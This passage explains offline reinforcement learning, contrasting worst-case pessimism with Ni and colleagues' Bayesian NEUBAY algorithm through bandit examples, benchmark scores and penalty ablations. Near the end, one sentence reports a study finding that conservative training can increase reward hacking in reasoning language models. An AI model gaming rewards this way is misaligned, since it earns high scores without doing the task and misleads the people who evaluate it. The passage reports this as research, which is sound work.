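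For example, suppose the data cover 100 states equally, and the average squared error in the Bellman equation can be at most 0.01. One state could then have an error of 1 if the others had none. A set that treats the states separately has to allow an error of 1 in every state at once, so a policy that visits each state once could lose 100. If a single function has to satisfy the limit on the average, the same policy can lose at most 10, with an error of 0.1 in each state.

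When the value function is linear in d features and there are few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs about d times fewer samples than an earlier method that penalized each state and action separately. The exact version is too slow to use, but they also give a practical version with a slightly weaker guarantee. Li, Ma and Srebro point out, however, that the earlier method's guarantee holds for any distribution of starting states, because that method is pessimistic about every state.

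### Averaging over models instead

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline learning should be pessimistic at all. They show how broad the usual uncertainty sets are. A method that never considers actions outside the data behaves as if each such action led to the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the method in effect assigns each of these actions a value of −100. Other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which Ni and colleagues connect to the formula that Hansen and Sargent use for model misspecification.

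Their Bayesian alternative assigns probabilities to the models that fit the data and looks for the policy with the highest average return. The policy can use everything observed since it started, so it can try an unfamiliar action and abandon it if the results are bad.

In an example with two slot machines, called arms, the data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulls the first arm, even if the second is much better. A Bayesian agent tries the second arm briefly and then keeps the better one.

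Over 100 pulls, an agent could try the second arm ten times, stay with it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise switch to the first arm. If every payout probability for the second arm is equally likely beforehand, this rule earns about 60 on average, compared with 50 for always pulling the first arm. But if the second arm never pays, the rule earns only 45. No rule can guarantee more than 50, so always pulling the first arm is optimal under the worst-case objective.

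Ni and colleagues also compare how the two approaches depend on the data. One model that fits the data perfectly but is wrong elsewhere can make the worst-case guarantee useless, however improbable that model is. In the Bayesian analysis, the same model counts only in proportion to its probability. To prove that the Bayesian policy can do better, they construct a case similar to the two arms. The proof assumes that the Bayesian agent assigns the true model a positive probability.

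### Long simulations without a penalty

Without a penalty, the agent needs another way to avoid overestimating values. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and trains the policy in them, using one model at a time. When a simulated run ends early, the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, overestimating those rewards by 100 adds about 95 to the total after 5 steps but only about 8 after 256.

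Most earlier methods simulate only 1 to 20 steps because model errors build up, but NEUBAY often simulates 64 to 512. It still uses uncertainty to limit how far it strays from the data, stopping a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the average score on one set of walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

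They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots. Its average was below that of the best conservative method on both sets of walking and running tasks, by 80.1 to 83.6 on one and 64.7 to 73.3 on the other. It also trailed the best conservative method that learns a model on tasks with a robotic hand (21.1 to 28.1) and on mazes (28.8 to 64.9). But it had the highest average score on seven individual datasets, and the results depended strongly on the data:

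| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

If the data come from a poor policy, an agent that stays close to them will also perform poorly, so it has more to gain from trying other actions. Data are narrow when the policy that produced them nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, as in the cautious machine operator's records. Narrow data contain little information about the alternatives, so the probabilities that the Bayesian agent averages over may be badly wrong.

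Adding a penalty to NEUBAY separates the effect of pessimism from the rest of the algorithm. On the first set of walking and running tasks, a small penalty barely changed the average score, while the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect on individual datasets could be much larger. On a one-legged hopper with narrow data, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the mazes, every penalty made the results much worse, so no single setting worked well everywhere.

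More conservative offline training does not always make an agent safer if the agent keeps learning afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in language models trained to reason, such training can increase *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task well.

Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice, including for the methods they compared NEUBAY with, but a hospital with only old records could not do it. The scores also measure average performance in simulators, where failures do no harm. For safety-critical uses, they suggest bringing back the uncertainty penalty.
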